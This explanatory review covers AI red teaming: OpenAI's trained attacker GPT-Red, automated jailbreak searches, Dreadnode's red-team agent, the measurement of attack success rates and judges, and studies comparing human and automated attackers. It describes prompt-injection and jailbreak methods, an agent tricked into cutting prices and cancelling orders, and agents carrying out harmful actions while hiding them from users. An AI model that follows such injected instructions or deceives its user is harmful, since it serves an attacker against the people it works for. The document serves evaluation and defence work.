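An attacker also has to change its methods if the old ones stop working. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that trained alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for each successful attack, such as a prompt injection. The defenders earned one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. Without the second condition, a defender could have done well by refusing to do anything. As the defenders learned to resist one kind of attack, that kind earned GPT-Red less reward, so it had to find others.

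OpenAI built many realistic scenarios for this training. Each defined what GPT-Red could control, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and what counted as success. The company used about as much computing power as in some of its largest post-training runs, which shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text.

In a later test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised its attack on a close simulation, then used it on the real agent. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth more than $100 and offered it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. The test matters because the agent was a working product that GPT-Red had not trained on, although the simulation gave GPT-Red an advantage that an outside attacker might lack.

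GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on only 0.05% of its direct prompt injections. This shows that Sol learned to resist GPT-Red, but a different attacker might do better. Gray Swan supplied a more independent test, a set of 1,810 prompt injections from its public competitions. OpenAI estimates that an attacker with 15 attempts at each scenario has a success rate of 27.0% against Sol and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra, which had more of this training. The improvement therefore extends beyond GPT-Red's attacks, though Astra is still vulnerable.

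### The GPT-5.6 campaign

OpenAI also used automation to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before its release in July 2026. OpenAI says the search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, which is about 80 years of computing on a single chip. The search combined optimisation-based search, reinforcement learning and test-time search, in which the attacker uses extra computing power to look for an attack during the test itself.

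OpenAI used CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, to test the best universal jailbreak it had found. With the safeguards initially set to monitor but not block, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's abilities. With blocking switched on, the attacker could complete 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the figure fell to 0%.

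The fall from 83.0% to 10.0% shows how effective the existing safeguards already were. The model could use tools hundreds of times in each task, and the attacker had to get past the safeguards throughout. For example, an attack with a 99% chance of passing each of 200 independent checks would pass all of them only about 13% of the time.

The final zero covers only one jailbreak on one cybersecurity benchmark, after OpenAI had used what it learned from that jailbreak to improve the safeguards. It is good evidence that the fix worked, but it does not mean that attackers in general had no chance of success, and it doesn't cover biology.

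Other testers soon found more jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute found universal ones in every round of its own testing, and they often took only hours to develop. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them, apparently without weakening its abilities. The institute had inside information that ordinary attackers lack, including the exact wording of the safeguards' rules. Still, jailbreaks remained after 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search. OpenAI accepts that any model probably has some, and wants them to take considerable time and effort to find.

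In its later automated campaign on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also tried systematic variations of old jailbreaks. None produced a working exploit on ExploitBench, so testing only old attacks and their variations would have missed the jailbreaks that OpenAI found by searching for new methods.

Much of this testing used privileged access to Astra's written reasoning and to the internal rules of its safeguards. One part of the campaign took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, but this figure excludes the computing power the attackers used, so comparing it with the 700,000 hours for GPT-5.6 doesn't show that OpenAI tried less hard. OpenAI also says newer attackers such as GPT-Red find more with the same computing power.

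### Agents that run the whole exercise

In these campaigns, someone still has to choose the attack methods, connect them to the target and interpret the results. Dheekonda and colleagues at Dreadnode, a company that makes red-teaming software, have automated much of this work too. Their paper, subtitled "From Weeks to Hours", presents the company's own tool. Users describe what they want to test in ordinary language and an AI agent does the rest, whereas toolkits such as garak and PyRIT require users to write code or adjust settings.

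The agent can choose from more than 45 attack strategies and more than 450 ways to alter a prompt, such as translating or encoding it. It writes and runs a program that carries out the attacks, then collects the results. Other software then scores each reply, rates how serious any failure is and matches it to categories in published security frameworks.

Dheekonda and colleagues tested the agent on Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta. They gave the agent 68 goals involving harmful content or unfair bias. It ran 674 attacks, which took 7,727 attempts, and finished in about three hours without anyone writing code. They reported a success rate of 85%.

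That figure is misleading. It divides 573 "findings" by 674 attacks, but the paper classes only 401 attacks (59.5%) as jailbreaks. Another 20 got partial compliance and 253 ended in refusal. Jailbreaks and partial compliance total 421, so at least 152 of the findings must be refusals. The paper also lists exactly 152 low-severity findings, which suggests that it counted refusals with a low score as successes. The 59.5% figure also depends on an automated judge, Kimi K2, which was the attacker too.

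By the paper's generous count, attacks that left the request undisguised succeeded 80% of the time, while those that encoded it in Base64, a standard way of representing data as text, succeeded 75%. Encoding apparently didn't help, which fits the poor results of fixed disguises against Anthropic's models. Tree of Attacks with Pruning needed an average of 25.4 attempts per goal, compared with 9.4 for Crescendo, so a team with a limited budget might try Crescendo first on a similar model.

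The claim about time is weaker than the subtitle implies. The three-hour figure comes from one test with three attack strategies and five settings for altering prompts, one of which left them unchanged. Dheekonda and colleagues expect a full exercise to take days, based on their company's experience. They did not time a human team on the same task or check whether the agent chooses attacks as well as an expert would.

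People still decided what to test, how to interpret the results and how much risk to accept. In the Llama Scout test, the operator described the objectives and reviewed the findings. A reviewer can also overrule the judge, for example when it has counted a partly compliant answer with safety warnings as a full jailbreak, and the software then recalculates the totals.

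## How is a successful attack counted, and what does a result prove?

Whoever publishes an attack success rate chooses what counts as a success and what to divide the successes by. In Dheekonda and colleagues' test of Llama Scout, for example, the 401 jailbreaks were 59.5% of the attacks but only about 5% of the 7,727 attempts those attacks took.

### Attempts and goals

A per-attempt rate is the share of attempts that succeed. A per-goal rate is the share of goals that an attacker achieves at least once, however many attempts this takes. Suppose a tester tries three attacks once each on four forbidden requests:

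| Attack | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | Success | Failure | Failure |
| B | Failure | Failure | Success | Failure |
| C | Success | Failure | Failure | Failure |

Four of the 12 attempts succeeded, so the per-attempt rate is 33%. For three of the four requests, at least one attack worked, so the per-goal rate is 75%. The best single attack, A, worked on 50% of the requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that researchers call several such calculations the "attack success rate" and often don't explain which one they used.

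Someone looking for a universal jailbreak cares most about the best single attack, but testers define "universal" differently. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) counts a jailbreak as universal only if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. Attack A would not meet that threshold. OpenAI's rule for GPT-5.6 required forbidden output on several different examples. A tester who picks A because it did best on these four requests will probably overestimate how well it works on new ones. Choosing the attack on one set of requests and scoring it on another is fairer.

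### How repetition raises the rate

Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of success and no attempt affects another. The chance that k attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1%, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, 63% within 100 and 99% within 500. The developer could therefore truthfully report that 99% of attempts fail, even though an attacker who keeps trying will almost always succeed.

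Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* avoids this confusion by reporting the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For jailbreaks that seek help with chemical weapons, that chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates make both systems look fairly safe, but if every attempt had the same odds, an attacker with 50 attempts would succeed about 51% of the time against Astra and 95% against Neon.

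Chouldechova and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in Huang and colleagues' comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. One attack, which adds calculated text to a request, had a success rate of 31%. The other, which leaves the request alone and varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words, had a success rate of 89%. But the first rate was based on one answer to each request, and the second on the most promising of 392. If each answer had only a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 answers would include at least one harmful answer 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical study that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

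They also tried sending the same forbidden request 50 times, which is about the simplest attack possible. With the randomness turned up, a small version of Llama 2 complied at least once with 83% of 160 requests. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 jailbreaks on this model, with about 50 attempts at each request, and reported 88% for the best jailbreak and less than 60% for most of the others. The two teams used different judges, so the five-point gap may not reflect a real difference. Llama 2 is also an old model. Still, anyone who claims that a new jailbreak works should first check that it succeeds more often than repeating the original request.

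### When the formula fails

Repeating an attempt often helps less than the formula predicts. Arena, a company that ranks AI models by users' votes, published a test of 15 open-weight models on 3 December 2026. Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and gave each one to every model five times, according to the Chinese news report *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网, 2026). It added no jailbreaks, and the models ran as agents without internet access.

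On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Over five runs, they complied at least once with 28.8% of the requests, whereas the formula would predict 56%. The most compliant model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs and at least once in five runs with 68.3% of the requests, whereas the formula would predict about 95%.

The likely reason is that some requests are much easier than others. If a model always complies with one request in ten and never with the other nine, its success rate is 10% after one attempt and still 10% after a hundred, but putting the average of 10% into the formula gives 41% after five. The formula works for a single request with its own p, and using an average over different requests overstates the effect of repetition. The estimates for Astra and Neon above are therefore probably too high.

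Attempts can also affect each other. p rises if the attacker learns from each refusal, and falls if the company bans the account or updates a classifier. If a model always picks its most likely next word, it will give nearly the same answer to the same prompt each time, so repeating the prompt barely helps the attacker.

In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) used an automated attacker to write 384 attacks, then ran each one 50 times to measure how much their success rates differed. Many attacks almost never worked, but another group succeeded fairly often. Running each attack only once would have given about the same average success rate, but by chance some weak attacks would have succeeded and some strong ones would have failed.

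Two attackers with the same average success rate can pose different risks to a developer. Suppose both average 10%, but the first writes attacks that each work one time in ten, while the second writes nine useless attacks for every one that always works. The second attacker is probably more dangerous, because anyone who finds the good attack can reuse it or pass it on.

Even 50 runs give only a rough estimate of an attack's success rate. An attack that works 2% of the time has a 36% chance of failing in all 50. Freenor and colleagues also used GPT-4o as attacker, target and judge, so a weakness in that model could have affected every part of the experiment.

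### What counts as harmful

A success rate also depends on which requests the testers consider harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written to break AI companies' rules. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of those rules forbids. Of ten requests about political activities, they judged that one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates of over 80% in this category against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented this as a failure to enforce the policy. Many of those successes may have been correct answers to permitted questions.

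Failure rates for different kinds of harm are also hard to compare, because a model may fail more often on fraud than on hacking simply because the testers wrote easier requests about fraud. Using requests from real users makes the comparison more meaningful, since the rates then reflect what people actually ask. In Arena's test, which drew on real conversations, models complied with 18.9% of requests about fraud and 11.6% of those about cyberattacks. That gap still depends on how Arena chose 735 requests from 180,000 conversations.

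Evaluators must also decide how much help counts as success. A model might comply but add warnings, or confidently give instructions that wouldn't work. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) argues that a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" hides the different parts of safety, such as whether the model refused, whether it gave enough warnings and whether its answer was useful. Developers therefore need separate severity scales.

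It is harder to judge whether an attack on an agent succeeded, because agents act as well as write. 凤凰网 reports that in 29.5% of cases in Arena's test, the model refused in the end but had already used a tool. A judge who read only the final message would count these cases as successful defences.

### How a judge's mistakes change the result

Even with a clear definition of harm, a judge will make mistakes, and false alarms matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 10 are harmful. A judge catches nine of the 10 but also wrongly flags 2% of the 990 harmless answers, or about 20. It reports about 29 successes, a rate of 2.9% when the true rate is 1%, and more than two-thirds of those reported successes are false alarms.

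Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula. If r is the true success rate, c is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then on average:

reported rate = c × r + f × (1 − r)

In the example, the reported rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99, or 2.9%. With the same judge, it would be 2% for a model that never gave a harmful answer and 46% for a model that gave harmful answers half of the time. The judge therefore overstates the failure rate when failures are rare and understates it when they are common. If people check enough of the judge's verdicts to estimate c and f, testers can calculate the true rate as (reported rate − f) ÷ (c − f).

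If a single flagged answer counts as success, repeated attempts make a false alarm much more likely. This judge has an 87% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers, so an attack that only generates a lot of text could appear to work on most goals.

Using the same judge for two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that each give harmful answers half of the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. If the judge catches 90% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the measured attack success rate is 60%. If it catches 76% of the second system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 46%. The second system looks safer, although the two are equally vulnerable.

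The choice of judge can reverse which model appears easier to attack. When Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked two Claude models, the success rate under a judge that applied fixed rules was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under an AI judge, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

### How reliable automated judges are

Earlier research had found that automated judges agreed closely with people. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, argue that those checks did not cover the strange answers that attacks often produce. They had people rate thousands of answers from four open-weight models, then tested four automated judges on a selection in which half of the answers were harmful, so guessing would get 50% right. One judge was right about only 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain harmful requests, and 58% of the larger Gemma 27B's.

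The title probably makes automated judges sound less accurate than they are in ordinary use. People rated only the answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded the many plain refusals that most judges would classify correctly, so accuracy across all answers could be much higher. But the judges' poor performance on flagged answers is still worrying, because testers count those answers as successful attacks.

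These errors also changed which attack looked best. The Best-of-N attack sends slightly altered copies of a request, up to 10,000 in this study, and keeps the answer that a judge scores as most harmful. It appeared to be the most successful in one comparison, but it had the lowest success rate after Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

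A panel of judges doesn't solve the problem, because its members may share the same weaknesses. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. Requiring four of five judges to agree, as the study of Anthropic's Fable models did, may have removed some false alarms, but agreement alone doesn't prove that the remaining successes were real.

The instructions that testers give a judge also affect the result. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same answers under 12 sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from rephrasing the instructions, not from changing the method of judging.

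The rate for copyright varied by 39.6 percentage points depending on the wording, but the rate for chemical and biological harms varied by only 4.3. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate of harmful answers under all 12 sets of instructions, while GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes swapped ranks. The ranking of two models may therefore hold even with a poorly chosen judge if the gap between them is large, but may not if it is small. Zhang did not compare the verdicts with human ones, so the experiment doesn't show which instructions were best.

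A model's writing style can also mislead a judge, so a model with an unusual style could appear safer than it is. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested safety judges on 300 examples and then on versions of them in a different style. According to Zhang, small style changes raised the share of harmful answers that a judge missed by as much as 24 percentage points.

### What it means to find nothing

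When a red team reports no successful attacks, how reassuring that is depends partly on how many attempts it made. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 100 failures, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3%, and after 1,000 failures, below about 0.3%.

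If none of n attempts succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 attempts. If the true rate were 0.3%, another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success, and a popular product can receive far more requests than that in a day. If the judge catches only 90% of successes, the limit rises to about 3.3/n.

The calculation also covers only the kinds of attack that the testers tried. Sending 1,000 requests with the same disguise is closer to testing one attack than 1,000. OpenAI found new jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra that no number of failed variations on old ones could have ruled out.

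Human testers adapt as they work, so their attempts are not independent, and hours of expert effort may be a more useful measure than the number of prompts. But one can treat each person as a single trial. None of the 405 people in Anthropic's early test of its classifiers found a universal jailbreak that met the company's standard. By the same rule, the success rate for testers of similar skill, working for a similar time, would be below about 0.7%, so as many as 70 or so out of 10,000 such people might still succeed. This estimate assumes that the 405 worked separately and were typical of the people who might attack the product, so it does not cover criminals with more time or new ideas.

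### Counting needless refusals

A system that refused every request would get a perfect score against attacks, but it would be useless. A developer can also lower the attack success rate by using a stricter classifier that blocks more harmless questions. Readers therefore also need to know how often the system refuses harmless requests.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a safety index on 1 December 2026. *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes how the index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, giving more weight to refusals. Suppose the weights were two to one (the real ones may differ). A model that refused every request would get 100% on the harmful ones and 0% on the harmless ones, and score 67. A model that refused 90% of the harmful requests and answered 90% of the harmless ones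 would score 90. If the index counted only refusals of harmful requests, the first model would score 100 and the second 90, even though the first would be useless.

The harmless requests cover the same subjects as the harmful ones. This matters because a model could easily answer questions about cooking while refusing every question about chemistry. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes an older benchmark based on the same idea. Its 450 prompts include harmless ones that sound dangerous and unsafe ones that closely resemble them. The lab lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them.

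Artificial Analysis built its index from four public tests and its own test of common jailbreak techniques. It started with harms that almost everyone condemns and left out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where people disagree about the right answer. This should make the judge's work easier, but a high score is little evidence of how a model handles those subjects. The index also doesn't yet cover the more sophisticated attacks that a skilled red team would try.

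Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without any safety classifiers. This matches what an attacker would face, but a closed model's score may include protection from the system around it, so if it beats an open model, its training may not be the reason.

### Is red teaming "security theatre"?

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* criticised red teaming as security theatre, meaning measures that make people feel safe without making them much safer, partly because the practice is vague. A company can choose the testers, the forbidden requests, the definition of success and the day on which testing stops, and then announce that experts have tested its model. If it publishes none of these choices, outsiders can't tell whether the system is strong or the test was weak.

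Other critics think that even a well-run exercise tests for the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study of the 2023 exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference, in which Friedler and colleagues concluded that red teaming can't properly assess or reduce the harms that arise when people use AI in society. For example, an attacker in a chat window can find out whether a model will write an insult, but not how the model affects a school where hundreds of pupils use it.

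Defenders reply that much red teaming was never meant to measure safety. Chouldechova and colleagues, who are very critical of how researchers compare success rates, accept that red teaming can serve as an "existence proof". One confirmed attack proves that a system can fail in a particular way, even without a representative sample or a comparison with other systems. Red teamers can also discover failures that no one had thought to put in a benchmark, such as the spoken scams that Microsoft's testers tried. Anthropic has described red teaming as a qualitative method that can come before automated, quantitative tests.

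This is a good defence of red teaming as a way to find and fix problems. OpenAI's search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 was more than a performance, because it led the company to strengthen the safeguards. But the defence doesn't help a company that uses red teaming to claim that its product is safe. A successful attack proves that a model can be jailbroken, but failing to find one proves very little unless the company also reports what the testers tried, how often, what access they had and how they judged the answers.

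## Do people or machines find more?

A fair comparison of human and automated attackers has to match what each side tried, how often, with what access and how the results were judged. Published comparisons rarely do this, and their results conflict. People as a group beat a strong automated attacker in a 2025 competition, but OpenAI reported in 2026 that its own automated attacker had beaten people by a wide margin.

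### The Crucible study

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attack attempts on Crucible, a free site where people practise attacking language models. Dreadnode, the company whose agent attacked Llama Scout, ran the site and employed the researchers, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

In most of Crucible's 30 puzzles, the attacker had to extract a secret that a model had instructions to protect. In others, the attacker had to make the model produce an exact phrase or get an assistant to run a forbidden command. People could type into a chat window or send attempts from their own program, for which the site supplied sample code. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 people took part.

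The main comparison is by case, meaning one person's work on one challenge. People who used any automation solved the challenge in 69.5% of cases, compared with 47.6% for people who worked only by hand. Among the automated cases, the success rate was 76.9% for the 160 that used only automation and 63.1% for the 187 that combined automated and manual work.

In the paper, 347 of the 6,627 cases (5.2%) were automated, counting each person once for every challenge they tried. The abstract wrongly describes this as 5.2% of users, and the introduction wrongly describes it as 5.2% of attacks.

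Automation accounted for a much larger share of the attempts. The paper gives averages of 472.5 attempts per automated "session" and 8.0 per manual one. With 868 automated sessions, that would be about 410,000 automated attempts, nearly twice the total for the whole site. If the averages are per case instead, they add up almost exactly to the site's total. On that reading, about three quarters of all attempts came from people who automated at least some of their work.

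On that reading, the automated cases took about 680 attempts per solved challenge, and the manual ones about 17. The difference hardly matters on a practice site, but it could matter a lot against a product that bans suspicious accounts.

### Which puzzles suited whom

Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges. These are some of the clearest results in each direction:

| Challenge | What the attacker had to do | People who tried | Solved by hand | Solved with automation |
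|---|---|---|---|---|
| turtle | Get an assistant to run a forbidden command | 87 | 8% | 75% |
| popcorn | Read a protected database table | 26 | 0% | 50% |
| whatistheflag | Extract a secret from the model's instructions | 394 | 71% | 100% |
| librarian | Read protected parts of a database | 82 | 41% | 25% |
| squeeze2 | Extract a secret too long for one answer | 94 | 57% | 50% |
| extractor | Extract protected knowledge | 831 | 33% | 27% |

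Some of these percentages are based on very few people. Only about four people used automation on each of the turtle and librarian challenges. The five challenges where manual work did better had only about 40 automated cases in total.

Mulla and colleagues conclude that automation suits challenges that need systematic search, while people sometimes do better where a creative idea helps. In one of their examples, a program solved the popcorn challenge on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up. In another, a person solved whatistheflag on the twelfth attempt by presenting the request as a game. But the pattern across challenges is less clear. Popcorn and librarian both involve getting protected data out of a database through a chatbot, yet automation did better on one and people on the other.

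When people did succeed by hand, they were usually quick, with a median time to a solution of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes with automation. The paper describes this as about 5.2 times faster, but the medians give a ratio of nearly eight. On one puzzle that the researchers class as systematic, people took 3.9 minutes and automation took 25.8. The paper also reports that automation solved the popcorn challenge twice as fast as people did, but its table lists no manual solution for that challenge.

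The difference in speed is probably misleading, as the researchers partly acknowledge. People have no reason to automate a puzzle they have already solved by hand in two minutes, so they use automation on the harder ones. The researchers' first sorting rule also classed any session of ten or fewer attempts as manual, so it could misclassify a program that succeeded almost immediately.

### Does automation cause the higher success rate?

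Crucible's users chose their own methods, so the comparison is partly between persistent people and casual visitors. Someone who can write an attack program may also know more about language models and be more determined to win. The median user made only 18 attempts across all challenges, and anyone who tried a puzzle three times and left counts as a manual failure. The sorting rules make this problem worse by classing every session of more than 1,000 requests as automated.

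The choice of challenges doesn't explain the gap. If the automated cases had succeeded at the manual rate for each challenge, about 48% would have been solved, almost the same as the manual average. The gap therefore comes from some mixture of better tools, better attackers and more effort. To separate these, Dreadnode would have to assign people at random to work by hand or with a program.

It was also hard to tell who had automated their attacks. The researchers used two AI models to classify the less obvious sessions. One labeled 580 sessions as automated and the other labeled 881.

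A puzzle is also an easier target for a program than a live product. Attackers on Crucible learn at once whether they have found the secret, so a program needs no judge and can't mistake a failed attack for a success. Many of the challenges ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Mixtral, which were old models by 2025. The study is good evidence that persistent automated search solves puzzles that most people abandon, but weak evidence about current products with classifiers and account bans.

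### The Attacker Moves Second

Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations made a stronger comparison. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some of these defences add protective instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, and others use a classifier or a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

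Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence they tested and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them, whereas most of the defences' designers had reported rates close to zero. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, failed in 2% of tests with a fixed set of attacks, but in 96% of tests with an automated search that adapted its attacks. A classifier called PIGuard did better than most, but the search still succeeded against it 71% of the time.

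The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants attacked agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents use simulated tools for tasks such as handling email and booking travel. They beat every challenge without knowing which model they faced or whether it had a defence.

The comparison covers 29 scenarios that both human contestants and the automated search attacked, each combining a defence with a particular model. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them using up to 800 queries per scenario. The contestants as a group also needed fewer queries.

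This comparison overstates people's lead, because the human result combines many independent attackers, each of whom raised the chance of at least one success, while the automated search had one run per scenario. Nasr and colleagues therefore also compared individuals. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

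The researchers explain why even this comparison isn't fair. Contestants ranged from experts to beginners, and some sent the same attack repeatedly, so the average entry understates what a skilled person can do. Each attempt also takes a person much longer than it takes a program, so a program may need far more attempts and still finish sooner. Contestants put more effort into some scenarios than others, while the program treated them all alike.

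The search and the contestants also had different information. When the search attacked a classifier, it received the classifier's score for each attempt. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but nobody told them there was a classifier.

The competition's raw percentages show how much these conditions matter. Of the submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% succeeded without a defence called Spotlighting and 43.7% succeeded with it. The defence probably didn't make the model that much weaker. Contestants scored more for shorter attacks, so anyone who found a working attack had a reason to submit more versions of it. This may have raised the success rate wherever somebody succeeded early.

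Nasr and colleagues conclude that developers can't yet rely on automated attacks alone, though they expect their automated search would improve with several independent runs.

### GPT-Red against human contestants

By July 2026, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-Red, an attacker it had trained by reinforcement learning, outperformed people in prompt injection scenarios taken from a public competition. GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.1 was 84%, compared with 13% for people.

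The human attacks came from a competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and then gave the user no sign that anything had gone wrong.

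OpenAI ran GPT-Red in its own copy of the competition, but GPT-Red and the human contestants didn't compete on equal terms. GPT-Red had already had a lot of practice, much of it against OpenAI's models. The contestants divided their time among 13 models whose names they couldn't see. Their skills varied widely, and a few of them produced most of the successful attacks. Their successes were still rising steadily with the number of attempts when the competition ended, so they hadn't run out of attacks.

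Testing and revising attacks before submitting them explains part of the gap. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker. It did about as well as the human contestants when it had to write a single attack without first trying it on the target. It did much better when it could test and revise its attacks, and GPT-Red did better still. The contestants could also try an attack before submitting it, but each attempt took a person's time.

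The 84% and 13% also may not measure the same thing. OpenAI's announcement describes them as shares of scenarios, while its paper describes the comparison as one of average attack success rates. If the human figure is the average success rate of individual attacks, it doesn't show how many scenarios 464 people could collectively break. In the 2025 study, whether people or machines did better depended on which of these was measured.

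OpenAI warns that the result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not. But a gap this large is hard to explain by scoring alone. When the scenario is fixed and there are plenty of chances to rehearse, a specially trained attacker now probably finds more than a typical contestant.

### Seven experts and two programs

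A smaller study comes closer to comparing automated attacks directly with skilled people. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that turns outside text into a picture before the model reads it. They hired seven experienced red teamers, who spent 144 hours attacking four models at a cost of about $20,000. They also ran two automated attackers, one trained by reinforcement learning and one built around a language model that revised its own attacks.

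The experts worked on 42 combinations of a banking task and a harmful goal. The researchers then pooled every attack that the people and programs had found and tried all of them on each model. Without the defence, the results were:

| Target | Broken by the experts' attacks | Broken by all attacks pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 of 42 | 41 of 42 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
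| GPT-5.5 | 8 of 42 | 8 of 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 of 42 | 6 of 42 |

(The paper says that the pooled results cover 45 combinations, but its percentages for these four models only fit 42.)

On GPT-5.4 mini, the programs broke 15 combinations that seven experts had missed. On the two strongest models, they broke none that the experts had missed, but the researchers only reused attacks that the programs had developed against weaker models. The paper doesn't give the programs' results on the same 42 combinations without the experts' attacks, so it doesn't show how many the programs would have missed.

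The experts submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 worked on at least one model, with or without the defence. That comes to about $52 per working attack. The programs had fixed limits on their attempts, which the study didn't match to the experts' time or pay. The tasks were also narrow. Nasr and colleagues had left AgentDojo's banking tasks out of their own study because they considered them less realistic than the others.

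### Coverage or new ideas?

Supporters of automation mostly argue that it tests more possibilities than people can. Mulla and colleagues compare AI red teaming with website testing, where automatic scanners took over much of the search for common flaws. OpenAI argues that human exercises take a long time to design and run, and don't produce enough varied attacks to train a model to resist them.

There is strong evidence that programs find more than people when the target and goal are fixed. Programs broke combinations on GPT-5.4 mini that experts had missed. OpenAI's automated searches also found jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra after four outside organisations had failed to find one that met the company's criteria.

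But a program tests only the possibilities that somebody has included. When Dheekonda and colleagues tested their agent on Llama Scout, all its attacks had goals related to harmful content or bias. More attacks with the same goals wouldn't have revealed a flaw in the software around the model, such as the outdated video component that Microsoft's testers found. GPT-Red also starts with a goal and a place to put its attack.

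Other researchers think people are still the best source of new ideas. Nasr and colleagues point out that computer security experts use automated tools, but that new attacks come mainly from human ingenuity. The UK AI Security Institute's specialists found jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after OpenAI's long automated search, which supports this view, although the specialists had inside information and may have used automated methods too.

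Programs can now find new attacks as well as repeat old ones. In 2024, it was still reasonable to say that they only repeated old ones, and OpenAI itself complained about this. In December 2025, OpenAI said an attacker it had trained could find new, realistic prompt injections without help. An early version of GPT-Red later found that it could pass off its own text as the target's reasoning. OpenAI considered these attacks new at the time, and their success rate on GPT-5.1 reached 95% or more.

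These attacks were probably less new than OpenAI thought, because contestants in Gray Swan's competition had also faked models' reasoning in the spring of 2025. Still, a program that arrives at a strong attack by itself is doing more than working through a list. There is much less evidence that programs can notice a kind of harm nobody has asked them to look for. People may have their clearest remaining advantage here, but none of these competitions measured it, because the organisers always supplied the goals.

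### Combining people and programs

Microsoft argues for using both people and machines, as its own red team does. Mulla and colleagues recommend having a person find a promising approach and a program try many variations of it. OpenAI says it will keep using human red teamers alongside GPT-Red.

Crucible's results don't directly support this advice. People who combined manual and automated work succeeded less often than those who only automated, 63.1% against 76.9%. Many may have turned to automation only after failing by hand, which would leave the mixed group with the harder cases, so the gap probably doesn't mean that human involvement hurt.

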